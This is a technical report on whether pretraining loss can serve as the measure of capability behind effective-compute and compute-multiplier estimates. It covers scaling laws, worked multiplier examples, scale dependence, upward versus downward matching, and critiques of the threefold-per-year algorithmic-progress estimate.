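# Pretraining loss as the measure of capability behind effective-compute estimates

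## Effective compute, pretraining loss and the question they raise

Effective compute measures AI training runs by counting better methods as extra computing power. A run's physical compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Developers also improve their model designs, training procedures and data, so the same number of operations now achieves better performance than it used to. If a new method reaches the same performance as an old one with a third of the operations, researchers credit it with a compute multiplier of three (some papers write "compute-equivalent gain"). Effective compute is physical compute times that multiplier, always relative to a stated baseline method. For example, if a run with the new method uses $10^{25}$ operations, its effective compute is $3 \times 10^{25}$, because the old method would have needed that many operations to match it. OpenAI's 2020 post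 *AI and efficiency* compares this to adjusting dollars for inflation, since a fixed amount of compute could accomplish more in 2019 than in 2012.

The calculation depends on what "the same performance" means. For language models, performance has usually meant pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, and some developers' safety policies name loss as a measure. But the people who use effective compute mostly care about other things, such as whether a model can write software or help someone build a weapon. The rest of this report examines whether loss can stand in for those abilities.

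### Predicting the next token

Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns from a very large body of text by predicting each token from the ones before it. Tokens are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Given "She filled the kettle with", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 80% to "water", 2% to "milk" and almost nothing to "gravel". If the next word in the text is "water", the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its predictions, to make "water" a little more likely next time.

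The error at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. For "water" at 80% that is 0.22. If the sentence had ended in "milk", it would have been 3.9. Pretraining loss is the average of these errors over a text of $T$ tokens:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

This quantity is called cross-entropy. Its unit is the nat with natural logarithms and the bit with base two (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Lower is better, and researchers normally measure it on validation text kept out of the training data. Older papers tend to report perplexity, which is $e^L$. A loss of 2 nats gives a perplexity of about 7.4, which means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens.

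Losses per token are not comparable between models that split text into tokens differently. The program that does the splitting is called a tokenizer, and developers choose different ones. In the web text used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), a token covers 4.3 characters on average. Suppose one model has a loss of 2 nats per token on such text, and a second model predicts the text equally well overall but uses tokens of 3 characters each. The second model's loss would be only 1.4 nats per token, because the same total loss is spread over more tokens.

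The usual remedy is to divide the total error by something that no tokenizer can change. *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models* (2019) states the principle: the amount of information in a test text is the same however one segments it. Bits per byte applies this to the bytes in which a computer stores the text. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark of how well models fit many kinds of text, gives the formula as

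$$\mathrm{BPB} = \frac{-\ell}{B \ln 2}$$

where $\ell$ is the log-likelihood of the whole text (the sum of all those logarithms) and $B$ is the number of bytes. With one byte per character, as in plain English, both imaginary models score 0.67.

*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) calls bits per byte "tokenization-agnostic", and many papers describe it similarly. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) disputes this. The score depends on how many tokens the tokenizer produces per byte and on the model's loss in bits per token, and changing the tokenizer can change both. Bits per byte therefore gives two models' scores the same unit, but each score still depends on both the model and its tokenizer. This matters little if the tokenizer is counted as part of the method, but it matters when attributing a gain to, say, the model's architecture.

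### The floor under the loss

No predictor could bring the loss to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can know for certain which name a novelist will give the next character. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, therefore split the loss into two parts. The irreducible loss is the entropy of the text, which *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) describes as a property of the data and not of the model. The reducible loss is the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones, and it is the only part that better training can shrink.

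The floor's value is uncertain. Henighan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that even the largest language models gave no meaningful estimate of it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a value of 1.69 nats per token. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication from partly reconstructed data, reports 1.82.

A difference of that size was tolerable when models were far above the floor, but it is less so now. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) lists losses of 0.638 bits per byte for Kimi-K2-Base and 0.682 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, two large publicly released models, alongside an assumed floor of 0.593, all for short contexts of 512 bytes. The raw losses differ by 7%, but DeepSeek's model has twice the reducible loss of Kimi's when measured from the assumed floor (0.089 against 0.044). If the floor were 0.55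 instead, the ratio would be 1.5. Any statement about how much closer one model has come to perfect prediction therefore depends on an uncertain floor.

### Training compute and scaling laws

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. Kaplan and colleagues give a rule of thumb: training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Two of the six go into making the prediction and four into working out how to adjust the parameters. For a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens,

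$$C \approx 6ND$$

Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives the loss as a function of compute, model size or amount of data. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls roughly in proportion to $C^{-0.05}$ when developers divide the compute well between model size and data. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. Halving it would take about a million times the compute. Their formula has no floor, so it has to fail somewhere, as they point out themselves. Hoffmann and colleagues put one in:

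$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $E$ is the irreducible loss, the second term is the penalty for a model of finite size and the third is the penalty for finite training. $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that the researchers fit to the results of over 400 training runs.

These laws are empirical, and their theoretical basis is thin. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still treats it as unclear why cross-entropy should follow a power law. This is a reason for caution when extrapolating a curve far beyond the runs it was fitted to, as effective-compute estimates often must.

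### From image accuracy to loss

The idea of effective compute developed in research on images. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) tracked how much compute it took each year to train a network as good as AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet had 79.1% "top-5" accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of labelling photographs, which means that the right label was among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the images. Hernandez and Brown trained later networks from open-source code and counted the operations each one needed to reach that accuracy. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the compute requirement had halved every 16 months.

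Hernandez and Brown held performance fixed and measured compute, though the field was used to reporting accuracy, because gains in accuracy are hard to interpret. Going from 94.99% to 99.99% is far more impressive than going from 89% to 94%, though both are gains of five points. Compute savings also share a unit across different tests, unlike scores, so Hernandez and Brown could compare the result for images with a 61-fold saving in machine translation over three years.

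The estimated 44-fold gain depended on details of how the networks were trained. AlexNet had reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If training had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule for lowering the newer networks' learning rate during training. This often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four without meaningfully changing the networks' final accuracy.

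In the same paper, Hernandez and Brown combined their result with an earlier estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Efficiency on the AlexNet test had improved 25-fold by 2018, and multiplying the two gives a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. This is how much more compute it would have taken to match the systems of 2018 by scaling up the models of 2012 with more parameters and data but no better methods. They rightly called this estimate more speculative than the rest of the paper, since it applies a gain measured on one image test to game-playing and language systems as well.

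The method also cannot measure the progress that went into reaching a capability for the first time, because it compares an old system with newer ones that match it. No system before AlexNet had AlexNet's accuracy, and nobody was going to pay to scale up the older methods to find out how much compute they would have needed to reach it. Hernandez and Brown suspected that this unmeasured progress was the larger part of the total. They proposed to estimate it by fitting a scaling law to the old method and extending the curve. They pointed to the results of Kaplan and colleagues, who had just shown that language models follow such curves when performance is measured by cross-entropy loss.

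Later work on language models used loss instead of accuracy. The best-known example, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves about every eight months.

Loss had three advantages as a measure of capability. It changes smoothly, so it falls if a model's probability for the right token rises from 2% to 3%, whereas the score on an exam that marks answers right or wrong may not change. Training computes the loss anyway, so measuring it takes little extra work. Hoffmann and colleagues used the training loss as an unbiased estimate of the loss on new text, which was legitimate because their models never saw the same data twice. Loss was also available for old models, because researchers had for years tested language models on the same few collections of text. Ho and colleagues could therefore assemble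 231 usable models going back to 2012, most of which would have done very badly on a modern benchmark.

The main advantage of pretraining loss was probably its predictability. To calculate a compute multiplier, researchers need to know how the old method would have performed with more compute, and they can use a scaling law to estimate this without running the experiment. The choice of validation text also did not seem to matter much. Kaplan and colleagues found that as a model's loss fell on text like its training data, its loss on books and Wikipedia fell too, with a roughly constant gap between them.

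### What a match in loss leaves open

AlexNet was built to label photographs, so its accuracy measured the ability in question fairly directly. Pretraining loss is a less direct measure for language models, because few people want a model to predict Wikipedia articles. They want it for downstream tasks, such as answering exam questions or writing code. Developers also train a model further after pretraining. This post-training includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. It can greatly improve results on downstream tasks, but Ho and colleagues left it out of their estimate.

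In a newsletter post for Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, Anson Ho explains effective compute with a graph of "capabilities" against training compute, on which a better method shifts the curve to the left. He says in a note that "capabilities" is only an abstract concept here. When the post turns to real measurements, the vertical axis shows validation loss, and lower loss counts as higher capability. Ho had already raised the difficulty in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, where he wrote that what counts as a "level of performance" depends on the choice of benchmark and metric.

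There was good evidence that models with lower loss tend to be more useful. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model four times its size, but on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla had the lower loss on every part of a large and varied text collection. It also averaged 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher, though it did worse than Gopher in four of the subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics. This comparison shows that lower loss can bring better scores on average, but it doesn't show how models with the same loss compare.

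Effective-compute estimates raise the question of whether equal pretraining loss means equal capability. A compute multiplier treats two models as equivalent when their losses match, whatever methods produced them. If one of them still writes better code, a multiplier of three measured by loss does not hold for coding, and a single effective-compute figure for both loss and coding may be misleading.

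Even if pretraining loss determined what a model can do, a tenfold gain in effective compute might change its capabilities little at one level of loss and a great deal at another. Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that smooth improvement in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". Henighan and colleagues saw something similar in image models. The loss in predicting pixels levelled off as it neared its floor, but after fine-tuning on ImageNet, the models' ability to recognise what the pictures showed kept improving with model size.

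## How a compute multiplier is calculated from loss, and what the calculation assumes

Calculating a compute multiplier takes two loss curves, one for an old training method, A, and one for a new method, B. $L_A(C)$ is the lowest loss that A can reach with $C$ FLOP of training compute. $L_B(C)$ is the same for B, on the same validation text and in the same unit. The multiplier is the compute that A needs to reach B's loss, divided by the compute that B used:

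$$M(C) = \frac{L_A^{-1}\big(L_B(C)\big)}{C}$$

Here $L_A^{-1}$, the inverse of A's loss curve, gives the compute at which A reaches a given loss. The definition is equivalent to $L_A(M \cdot C) = L_B(C)$.

The general method works for any measure of performance. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) devised it in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* for techniques that developers add after training, such as teaching a model to use a calculator. To compare gains on tests with different units, they converted each gain into the extra training compute that would have produced it.

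### A worked example

Suppose that A's loss in nats per token follows this invented curve:

$$L_A(C) = 1.7 + \left(\frac{C}{10^{20}}\right)^{-0.05}$$

The floor is 1.7 and the second term is the reducible loss. At $10^{22}$ FLOP the reducible loss is $100^{-0.05} = 0.794$, so A's loss is 2.494. Now suppose that B reaches 2.452 with the same compute. To match it, A has to bring its reducible loss down to 0.752, and solving for the compute gives

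$$C' = 10^{20} \times 0.752^{-20} \approx 3 \times 10^{22}$$

The multiplier is therefore 3. The losses differ by only 0.042 nats, less than 2%, but A would need three times as much compute to close the gap. If B's loss were 0.01 nats lower, at 2.442, the multiplier would rise to about 3.9.

Small errors in measured loss therefore cause large errors in the multiplier, especially as loss approaches the floor. On A's curve, reducing loss by 0.01 nats requires 29% more compute at $10^{22}$ FLOP and 43% more at $10^{25}$.

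The curves also have to show the lowest loss each method can reach, or the multiplier will count mistakes in the old runs as gains from the new method. Davidson and colleagues therefore require that the baseline model be trained with the best split of its compute between model size and data. Other settings can matter just as much. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the Transformer, the standard design of today's language models, with the LSTM, an older type of network. They tried training a small LSTM with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, at the settings an earlier study had recommended. Its best loss was 6.5, against 5.9 without dropout. On the curve they fitted to larger LSTMs, closing that gap would take about eight times the compute. If they had kept dropout, much of the Transformer's apparent advantage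 would have come from training the LSTM badly.

The multiplier also depends on which compute is counted. Researchers normally count only the model's own training run, which overstates the gain from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of a larger language model, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. If we ignore the small loss of capability, the multiplier is about 33. But DistilBERT could not have existed without BERT. Counting both runs brings the total to 103% of BERT's compute and the multiplier to slightly below 1.

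### Loss as an ordinal scale

A compute multiplier compares how much compute two training methods need to reach the same loss, so it doesn't depend on how much a given drop in loss improves a model. This answers the objection that nobody knows how much intelligence a nat represents. A drop from 2.0 to 1.9 nats might add much more to what a model can do than a drop from 3.0 to 2.9.

In measurement theory, a scale's type determines which relabellings of its numbers preserve information. An interval scale, as Narens (1981) defines it, permits only linear relabellings, such as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Equal differences stay equal, so the size of a difference is meaningful. An ordinal scale permits any strictly monotonic relabelling, because its numbers only record an order. Finishing positions in a race are ordinal, since the gap between first and second place may be a tenth of a second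 or ten minutes.

The multiplier needs only an ordinal scale. To prove this, let $h$ be any strictly increasing function, and suppose that researchers report $h(L)$ instead of $L$. They then look for the number $M'$ that satisfies

$$h\big(L_A(M' \cdot C)\big) = h\big(L_B(C)\big)$$

A strictly increasing function never gives the same output for two different inputs. The equation therefore holds exactly when $L_A(M' \cdot C) = L_B(C)$, the equation that defines $M$. Because A's loss falls strictly with compute, that equation has only one solution, so $M' = M$. The same argument works for strictly decreasing functions, which turn a loss into a score where higher is better.

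Perplexity is one such relabelling. In the worked example, A's perplexity at $10^{22}$ FLOP is 12.1 and B's is 11.6. B's perplexity is 4.2% lower than A's, while its loss is only 1.7% lower, but A needs $3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP to match B on either measure. The multiplier would still be 3 if we cubed the loss or replaced it with any "intelligence score" that rises as loss falls.

Researchers have used the same idea for scores that are much less regular than loss. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) trained networks to play video games, including a shooting game called StarPilot. Reaching a score of 5 or 10 in StarPilot takes some skill at aiming and dodging, but reaching 15 or 20 takes little more, so equal gains in score do not reflect equal gains in skill. Hilton and colleagues replaced each score with the minimum compute needed to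 reach it, which they call intrinsic performance. This conversion kept only the order of the original scores, but the uneven learning curves then followed power laws.

A loss-based multiplier is a ratio between amounts of compute. FLOP counts have a true zero and meaningful ratios, so "three times as much compute" is a precise statement. The multiplier does not assume that equal drops in loss are equal gains in intelligence, and it does not measure how large a gain in intelligence has taken place. A claim that the new model is three times as capable, or that two successive threefold multipliers brought equal improvements, would need a separate theory of how capability grows with effective compute.

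The proof covers only monotonically increasing functions of loss on a single validation text. Model B may have a lower loss than model A on Wikipedia but a higher loss on computer code, and no such function can turn one ranking into the other. A multiplier measured on Wikipedia therefore applies only to predicting Wikipedia, unless one can show that the models rank the same way on other texts.

The proof also takes A's curve as known, but in practice researchers have to extrapolate it, so the multiplier again depends on the shape they assume for the curve. Suppose they have measured A's loss as 2.7 at $10^{20}$ FLOP and 2.494 at $10^{22}$ FLOP, and want to know how much compute A would need to reach 2.201. If the curve has a floor of 1.7, the answer is $10^{26}$ FLOP. If it has a floor of 1.8, it fits the two points equally well, but the answer is about $1.7 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. If B reached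 2.201 with $10^{25}$ FLOP, its multiplier is 10 with the first floor and about 17 with the second. The floors that different researchers have fitted to real language models differ by more than 0.1.

### The assumption that loss is sufficient

The assumption about intelligence comes in when people read a multiplier for loss as a multiplier for capability. Take a downstream task such as an exam. Suppose that a model's score depends on its loss through a function $g_A$ if developers trained it with A, and through $g_B$ if they trained it with B. The task-based multiplier is then the number $M_{\text{task}}$ that satisfies

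$$g_A\big(L_A(M_{\text{task}} \cdot C)\big) = g_B\big(L_B(C)\big)$$

Let $\ell$ be B's loss at compute $C$. By definition, A reaches the same loss with $M \cdot C$ FLOP, where $M$ is the loss-based multiplier. At this loss, A's model scores $g_A(\ell)$ and B's scores $g_B(\ell)$. The task-based multiplier equals $M$ only if these scores are equal. Equal scores are also sufficient, provided that A's score keeps rising with compute.

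Suppose that the same function $g$ holds for every training method. Then $g$ is just another relabelling of loss, and by the proof above, every task on which scores rise strictly as loss falls gives the same multiplier as loss itself. This assumption, that a model's loss determines its capabilities regardless of training method, is called the sufficiency of loss. It is much stronger than the common observation that models with lower loss tend to score better, which only requires $g_A$ and $g_B$ to slope the same way. They can do so and still give very different scores at the same loss.

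When sufficiency fails, a multiplier calculated from loss can miss an improvement entirely. Suppose that method A in the worked example scores 40% on an exam at $10^{22}$ FLOP, with a loss of 2.494, and 43% at $3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, with a loss of 2.452. Method B uses $10^{22}$ FLOP but replaces some of the web pages in the training data with textbooks. Its loss on the validation text is still 2.494, but it scores 43% on the exam. B's multiplier is therefore 3 by exam score but only 1 by loss.

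A multiplier calculated from loss can also be too high. A method might reduce loss to 2.452 by better predicting the menus and legal notices on web pages, while the model's exam score stays at 40%. The method's multiplier is then 3 when calculated from loss and 1 when calculated from exam score.

Loss is an average over all the tokens in a text, so one model could lower its loss by 0.01 nats through a tiny improvement on every token, and another through a one-nat improvement on one token in a hundred. If those rare tokens are the answers to arithmetic problems, the second model may have learned to calculate while the first may not have. The multiplier rises from 3 to 3.9 in either case.

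Without sufficiency, a method has a separate multiplier for each task, and these can differ widely. InstructGPT is OpenAI's method for training a model to follow instructions better, using human demonstrations and preferences. Davidson and colleagues estimated that it was worth more than 3,900 times the training compute for following instructions and more than 130 times on some other language benchmarks, but brought no gain on many benchmarks. This is an extreme case because the training targeted one skill, but no single number could serve as InstructGPT's multiplier. Davidson and colleagues warn that a technique worth five times the compute on one benchmark may not be worth that much overall.

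A compute multiplier calculated from task scores instead of loss may not exist. Suppose method A scores 25%, the chance level, on a four-option multiple-choice test at every scale up to $10^{23}$ FLOP. If method B also scores 25%, A matches it at all of those scales, so there is no single compute figure to use in the calculation. If B scores 30%, the multiplier depends on the scale at which A would rise above chance, which its scores so far don't indicate. The same problem arises when both methods score close to 100%.

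Sometimes researchers can still give a lower bound. For example, Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion parameters, trained to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. It beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train. Davidson and colleagues concluded that the gain from tools on those tests was equivalent to more than 20 times the training compute, but they could not say how much more.

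Loss avoids this problem over a wide range, because it keeps falling while exam scores are still at chance. A multiplier can therefore be calculated from loss where the scores can't provide one. But there is nothing in that range to check the multiplier against, and whether it will hold once the scores begin to rise depends on $g_A$ and $g_B$.

### When the multiplier depends on scale

Even for loss alone, a method's multiplier can vary with compute. A constant multiplier $m$ means that $L_B(C) = L_A(mC)$ at every $C$. On a graph with a logarithmic compute axis, B's curve is then A's curve shifted sideways by a fixed distance. For scaling laws of the kind used here, this happens only if both curves have the same floor and the same exponent.

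Suppose instead that B has the same floor as A but a slightly larger exponent:

$$L_B(C) = 1.7 + \left(\frac{C}{10^{20}}\right)^{-0.06}$$

Setting $L_A(M \cdot C)$ equal to this and solving gives

$$M(C) = \left(\frac{C}{10^{20}}\right)^{0.06/0.05 - 1} = \left(\frac{C}{10^{20}}\right)^{0.2}$$

The multiplier is 2.5 at $10^{22}$ FLOP and 10 at $10^{25}$ FLOP. It is scale-dependent, growing by 58% every time compute grows tenfold, even though B stays the same. Gundlach and colleagues measured this kind of difference in exponents between LSTMs and Transformers.

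The two curves cross at $10^{20}$ FLOP, and B is the worse method below that. A researcher who compared them at $10^{19}$ FLOP would find a multiplier of 0.63 and might discard B. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, call such methods compute-dependent and allow for this case, in which a method has no effect or even does harm at small scale but helps at larger scale. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), one experiment would be enough to find a method's multiplier if researchers somehow knew that the method was scale-independent. For a scale-dependent method, they have to test at many scales and fit a function.

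Scale dependence also affects how multipliers combine. Suppose a third method, D, needs half as much compute as B at every scale. D at $10^{25}$ FLOP then matches B at $2 \times 10^{25}$, where B's multiplier over A is 11.5, so D's multiplier over A is $2 \times 11.5 = 23$. Using B's multiplier at $10^{25}$, which is 10, would give 20 instead.

The rate of progress also depends on the baseline, so a growth rate for "algorithmic progress" means little unless the baseline is stated. Suppose a developer uses D for several years, invents nothing, and raises its compute tenfold each year. Its multiplier grows by 58% a year when measured against A but stays at 2 when measured against B. Gundlach and colleagues show the same effect with real architectures, using extrapolated curves. For a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, which use only part of the network for each token, the multiplier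 grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but does not grow relative to ordinary Transformers.

Very large multipliers can arise where the old method's curve flattens. If A's loss levels off at 2.3 and B reaches 2.25, no amount of compute lets A catch up, and the multiplier is undefined. If B's loss is just above the level where A flattens out, the multiplier is defined but may be enormous. Thomas Larsen, in a post arguing against effective compute, imagines a millionfold gain from replacing LSTMs with Transformers, even if the models' capabilities differ little. The arithmetic in his example is correct, since the old method would need a million times the compute, but such a large multiplier may reflect the old method's weakness at that scale more than the new method's strength.

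Most published estimates use one number per year and leave out scale. Ho and colleagues, for example, started from Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law and replaced the number of parameters $N$ and the amount of data $D$ with "effective" quantities that grow with the calendar year $Y$:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{\alpha'(Y - Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{\beta'(Y - Y_0)}$$

$Y_0$ is a reference year, and $\alpha'$ and $\beta'$ are the rates at which methods improve. Since compute is about $6ND$, the multiplier is $e^{(\alpha' + \beta')(Y - Y_0)}$. This depends only on the date, so a small university run and the largest commercial run of the same year get the same multiplier. The lead author, Anson Ho, later acknowledged in his Epoch AI post that this assumes all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which he called "clearly false".

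*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) makes a similar simplification for a capability score inferred from many benchmarks. It treats capability as a straight line in the logarithm of compute, with slope $k$ and height $b$, and its main estimate assumes that better methods raise only $b$. The lines for different methods are then parallel, so the multiplier is the same at every scale. If better methods also increase $k$, the multiplier changes with scale. The paper considers this possibility but leaves measuring it to future work.

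### Matching upwards and matching downwards

The definition used so far is based on matching upwards, which means calculating how much compute the old method would need to reach the new model's loss. The alternative is matching downwards, which means calculating how little compute the new method needs to reach the old model's loss. Hernandez and Brown matched downwards when they compared later networks with AlexNet. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* notes that people often conflate the two and leaves open which gives the larger multiplier.

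Matching upwards and matching downwards give the same multiplier if the curves are parallel, but generally not if the multiplier depends on scale. For the curves with exponents of 0.05 and 0.06, A reaches a loss of 2.262 at $10^{25}$ FLOP, and B reaches the same loss with only about $1.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. The multiplier is therefore 6.8 when matching downwards, compared with 10 when matching upwards.

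| Compute (FLOP) | Loss of A | Loss of B | Multiplier, matching upwards | Multiplier, matching downwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{19}$ | 2.822 | 2.848 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| $10^{20}$ | 2.700 | 2.700 | 1 | 1 |
| $10^{22}$ | 2.494 | 2.459 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| $10^{25}$ | 2.262 | 2.201 | 10 | 6.8 |

The two results are consistent because they compare the curves at different levels of loss. B's run at $10^{25}$ FLOP reaches the same loss as A's run at $10^{26}$, so matching upwards from that run of B or downwards from that run of A gives the same multiplier of 10. From a given amount of compute, matching upwards gives the larger multiplier when the new method's advantage grows with scale, as it does here, and the smaller one when the advantage shrinks.

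Effective compute is the compute the old method would have needed to equal the new run, so it requires matching upwards. A run of B at $10^{25}$ FLOP has an effective compute of $10^{26}$ FLOP. Using the downward multiplier by mistake would give $6.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, and A trained with that much compute would still have a loss 0.01 nats higher than B's.

Matching downwards is much easier than matching upwards. It requires a run of the new method that is smaller than an existing run, which anyone with the budget can do. Matching upwards usually requires extrapolating the old method's curve, whose floor and exponent are uncertain. This makes it tempting to measure the downward multiplier and use it as if it were the upward one.

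The performance level at which researchers match the methods can change the result a great deal. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) estimated progress in image classification at several accuracy levels on the same test, and their estimates differed more than tenfold. The compute needed to label 60% of images correctly at the first guess halved every 7.7 months. For 80% it halved every 6.7 months, and for 88%, close to the best results of the time, every 0.67 months.

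Whether to match upwards or downwards also depends on what the multiplier will be used for. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025) point out in *GATE*, an economic model of AI automation, that methods may get better at reproducing existing capabilities with less compute without extending the frontier as fast. Effective compute doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of progress, though they still consider it a useful enough abstraction to build their model on. Distillation is the clearest example. As Epoch AI notes, a developer that has never trained a model with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP can use distillation to reproduce its best model with less compute, but not to train a better model than it has ever had with the same $10^{25}$ FLOP. A large multiplier measured by matching downwards would therefore be a wrong forecast of new capabilities, even if it correctly measured the compute saved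 in reproducing existing ones.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given capability. As a simple case, it uses the pretraining loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and reports that the training time needed to reach that loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The same caution applies to this figure, because it compares methods at the loss of a small, old model. If newer methods gain more at larger scales, the methods of 2019 would need well over 700 times the compute to match the pretraining loss of a leading 2026 model. Cunningham and colleagues say that a fuller accounting would include both scale dependence and downstream capabilities.

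## What the loss-based estimates measured

Ho and colleagues produced the often-quoted estimate that better training methods multiply effective compute by about three each year. They fitted a statistical law to published results rather than retraining old models, so the estimate depends on the form of the law and on which models researchers happened to train and report.

### Where the threefold figure comes from

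Ho and colleagues gathered over 400 language models, mostly from about 200 papers, and tested 25 models themselves. For 231 models, published between 2012 and 2023, they had the perplexity, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training data that they needed. Their main analysis used at most three models per paper, which removed about 50 more. The test texts were WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which are collections of Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank, which is largely newspaper articles.

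They compared about 90 versions of their law by fitting each one to all the models but one and predicting the loss of the model left out. The version they preferred was

$$L = \frac{A_b}{N_{\text{eff}}^{\alpha}} + \frac{B_b}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\beta}}$$

where $N_{\text{eff}}$ and $D_{\text{eff}}$ are the effective parameters and effective data that grow exponentially with the calendar year. The constants $A_b$ and $B_b$ have separate values for each text collection $b$, but the exponents and the rates of progress are the same for all of them. Unlike Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, this one has no irreducible loss. Ho and colleagues left it out because their data gave a poor estimate of it, and they report that including it hardly changes the result.

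The fitted law converts a modest yearly fall in loss into a large compute multiplier. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of better methods lowers perplexity by around 10%, which reduces loss by 0.105 nats, or about 5% for a model with a loss of 2. In their fit, loss falls roughly as $C^{-0.05}$, so a 5% fall is equivalent to about tripling compute. If loss fell as $C^{-0.1}$ instead, the same improvement would be equivalent to multiplying compute by only 1.7. The estimate therefore depends as much on the slope of the scaling law as on how much the models improved.

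The central estimate is that better methods alone double effective compute every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a factor of 2.7 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. Pooling the ten versions of the law that predicted best gave a median of 7.8 months and a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months, or a factor of between 1.6 and 256 a year. "Three times a year" is therefore a rounded central value, and the data are compatible with much slower or faster progress.

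The fit also doesn't show which kind of efficiency improved. Its coefficients imply that effective data doubled about every nine months and effective parameters about every twelve years, but neither rate is statistically significant by itself. Versions of the fit that attribute more progress to parameters attribute less to data, and only the combined rate is reasonably well determined.

Ho and colleagues extrapolated the trend to a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, which they called a naive extrapolation. They observed no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data. Compounding also magnifies the uncertainty in the doubling time. Over nine years, doubling every 14.3 months gives a gain of about 190-fold, while doubling every 4.5 months gives about 17-million-fold.

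A separate check compared older models with later ones that reached the same loss using less compute. The comparison with Megatron-LM, a large model from 2019, gave a doubling time for effective compute of 14.9 months, and the comparison with GPT-2 gave 5.9 months. The two comparisons covered overlapping ranges of loss (2.87 to 3.06 and 2.79 to 2.93 nats), so much of this difference is probably noise from having few models to compare.

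Some of the measured progress may also come from changes in testing. A model can predict the next token better when it sees more of the preceding text, and developers have steadily increased the length of text their models can use. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that this could account for a loss reduction 10% to 60% as large as the one they credit to algorithms. Whether this is a flaw depends on the purpose of the estimate, since learning to use longer texts is also an improvement in method. Their fit also can't separate better algorithms from better training data. Differences in tokenizers seem to matter less, because a version of the law that adjusts for vocabulary size gives a doubling time of 8.0 months.

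### Better methods and bigger budgets

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that Ho and colleagues' estimate can be biased because developers' choice of how much compute to use may depend on how good their methods are. In fitting their law, Ho and colleagues assume that all models published in the same year used equally good methods. If developers with larger datasets in a given year also have better methods, Ho and colleagues will attribute some of the benefit of those methods to the extra data.

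In the fitted law, effective data grows at a rate of $\beta_{\text{year}}/\beta$, where $\beta_{\text{year}}$ measures how much the loss falls with each passing year and $\beta$ measures how much it falls with more data. If models trained on more data also tend to use better methods, the estimate of $\beta$ is too high and the estimated rate of progress is too low. If they tend to use worse methods, the estimated rate is too high. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% when the correlation between data and method quality was 0.5, and as 93% when it was −0.5. He warns against taking the exact sizes of these errors seriously.

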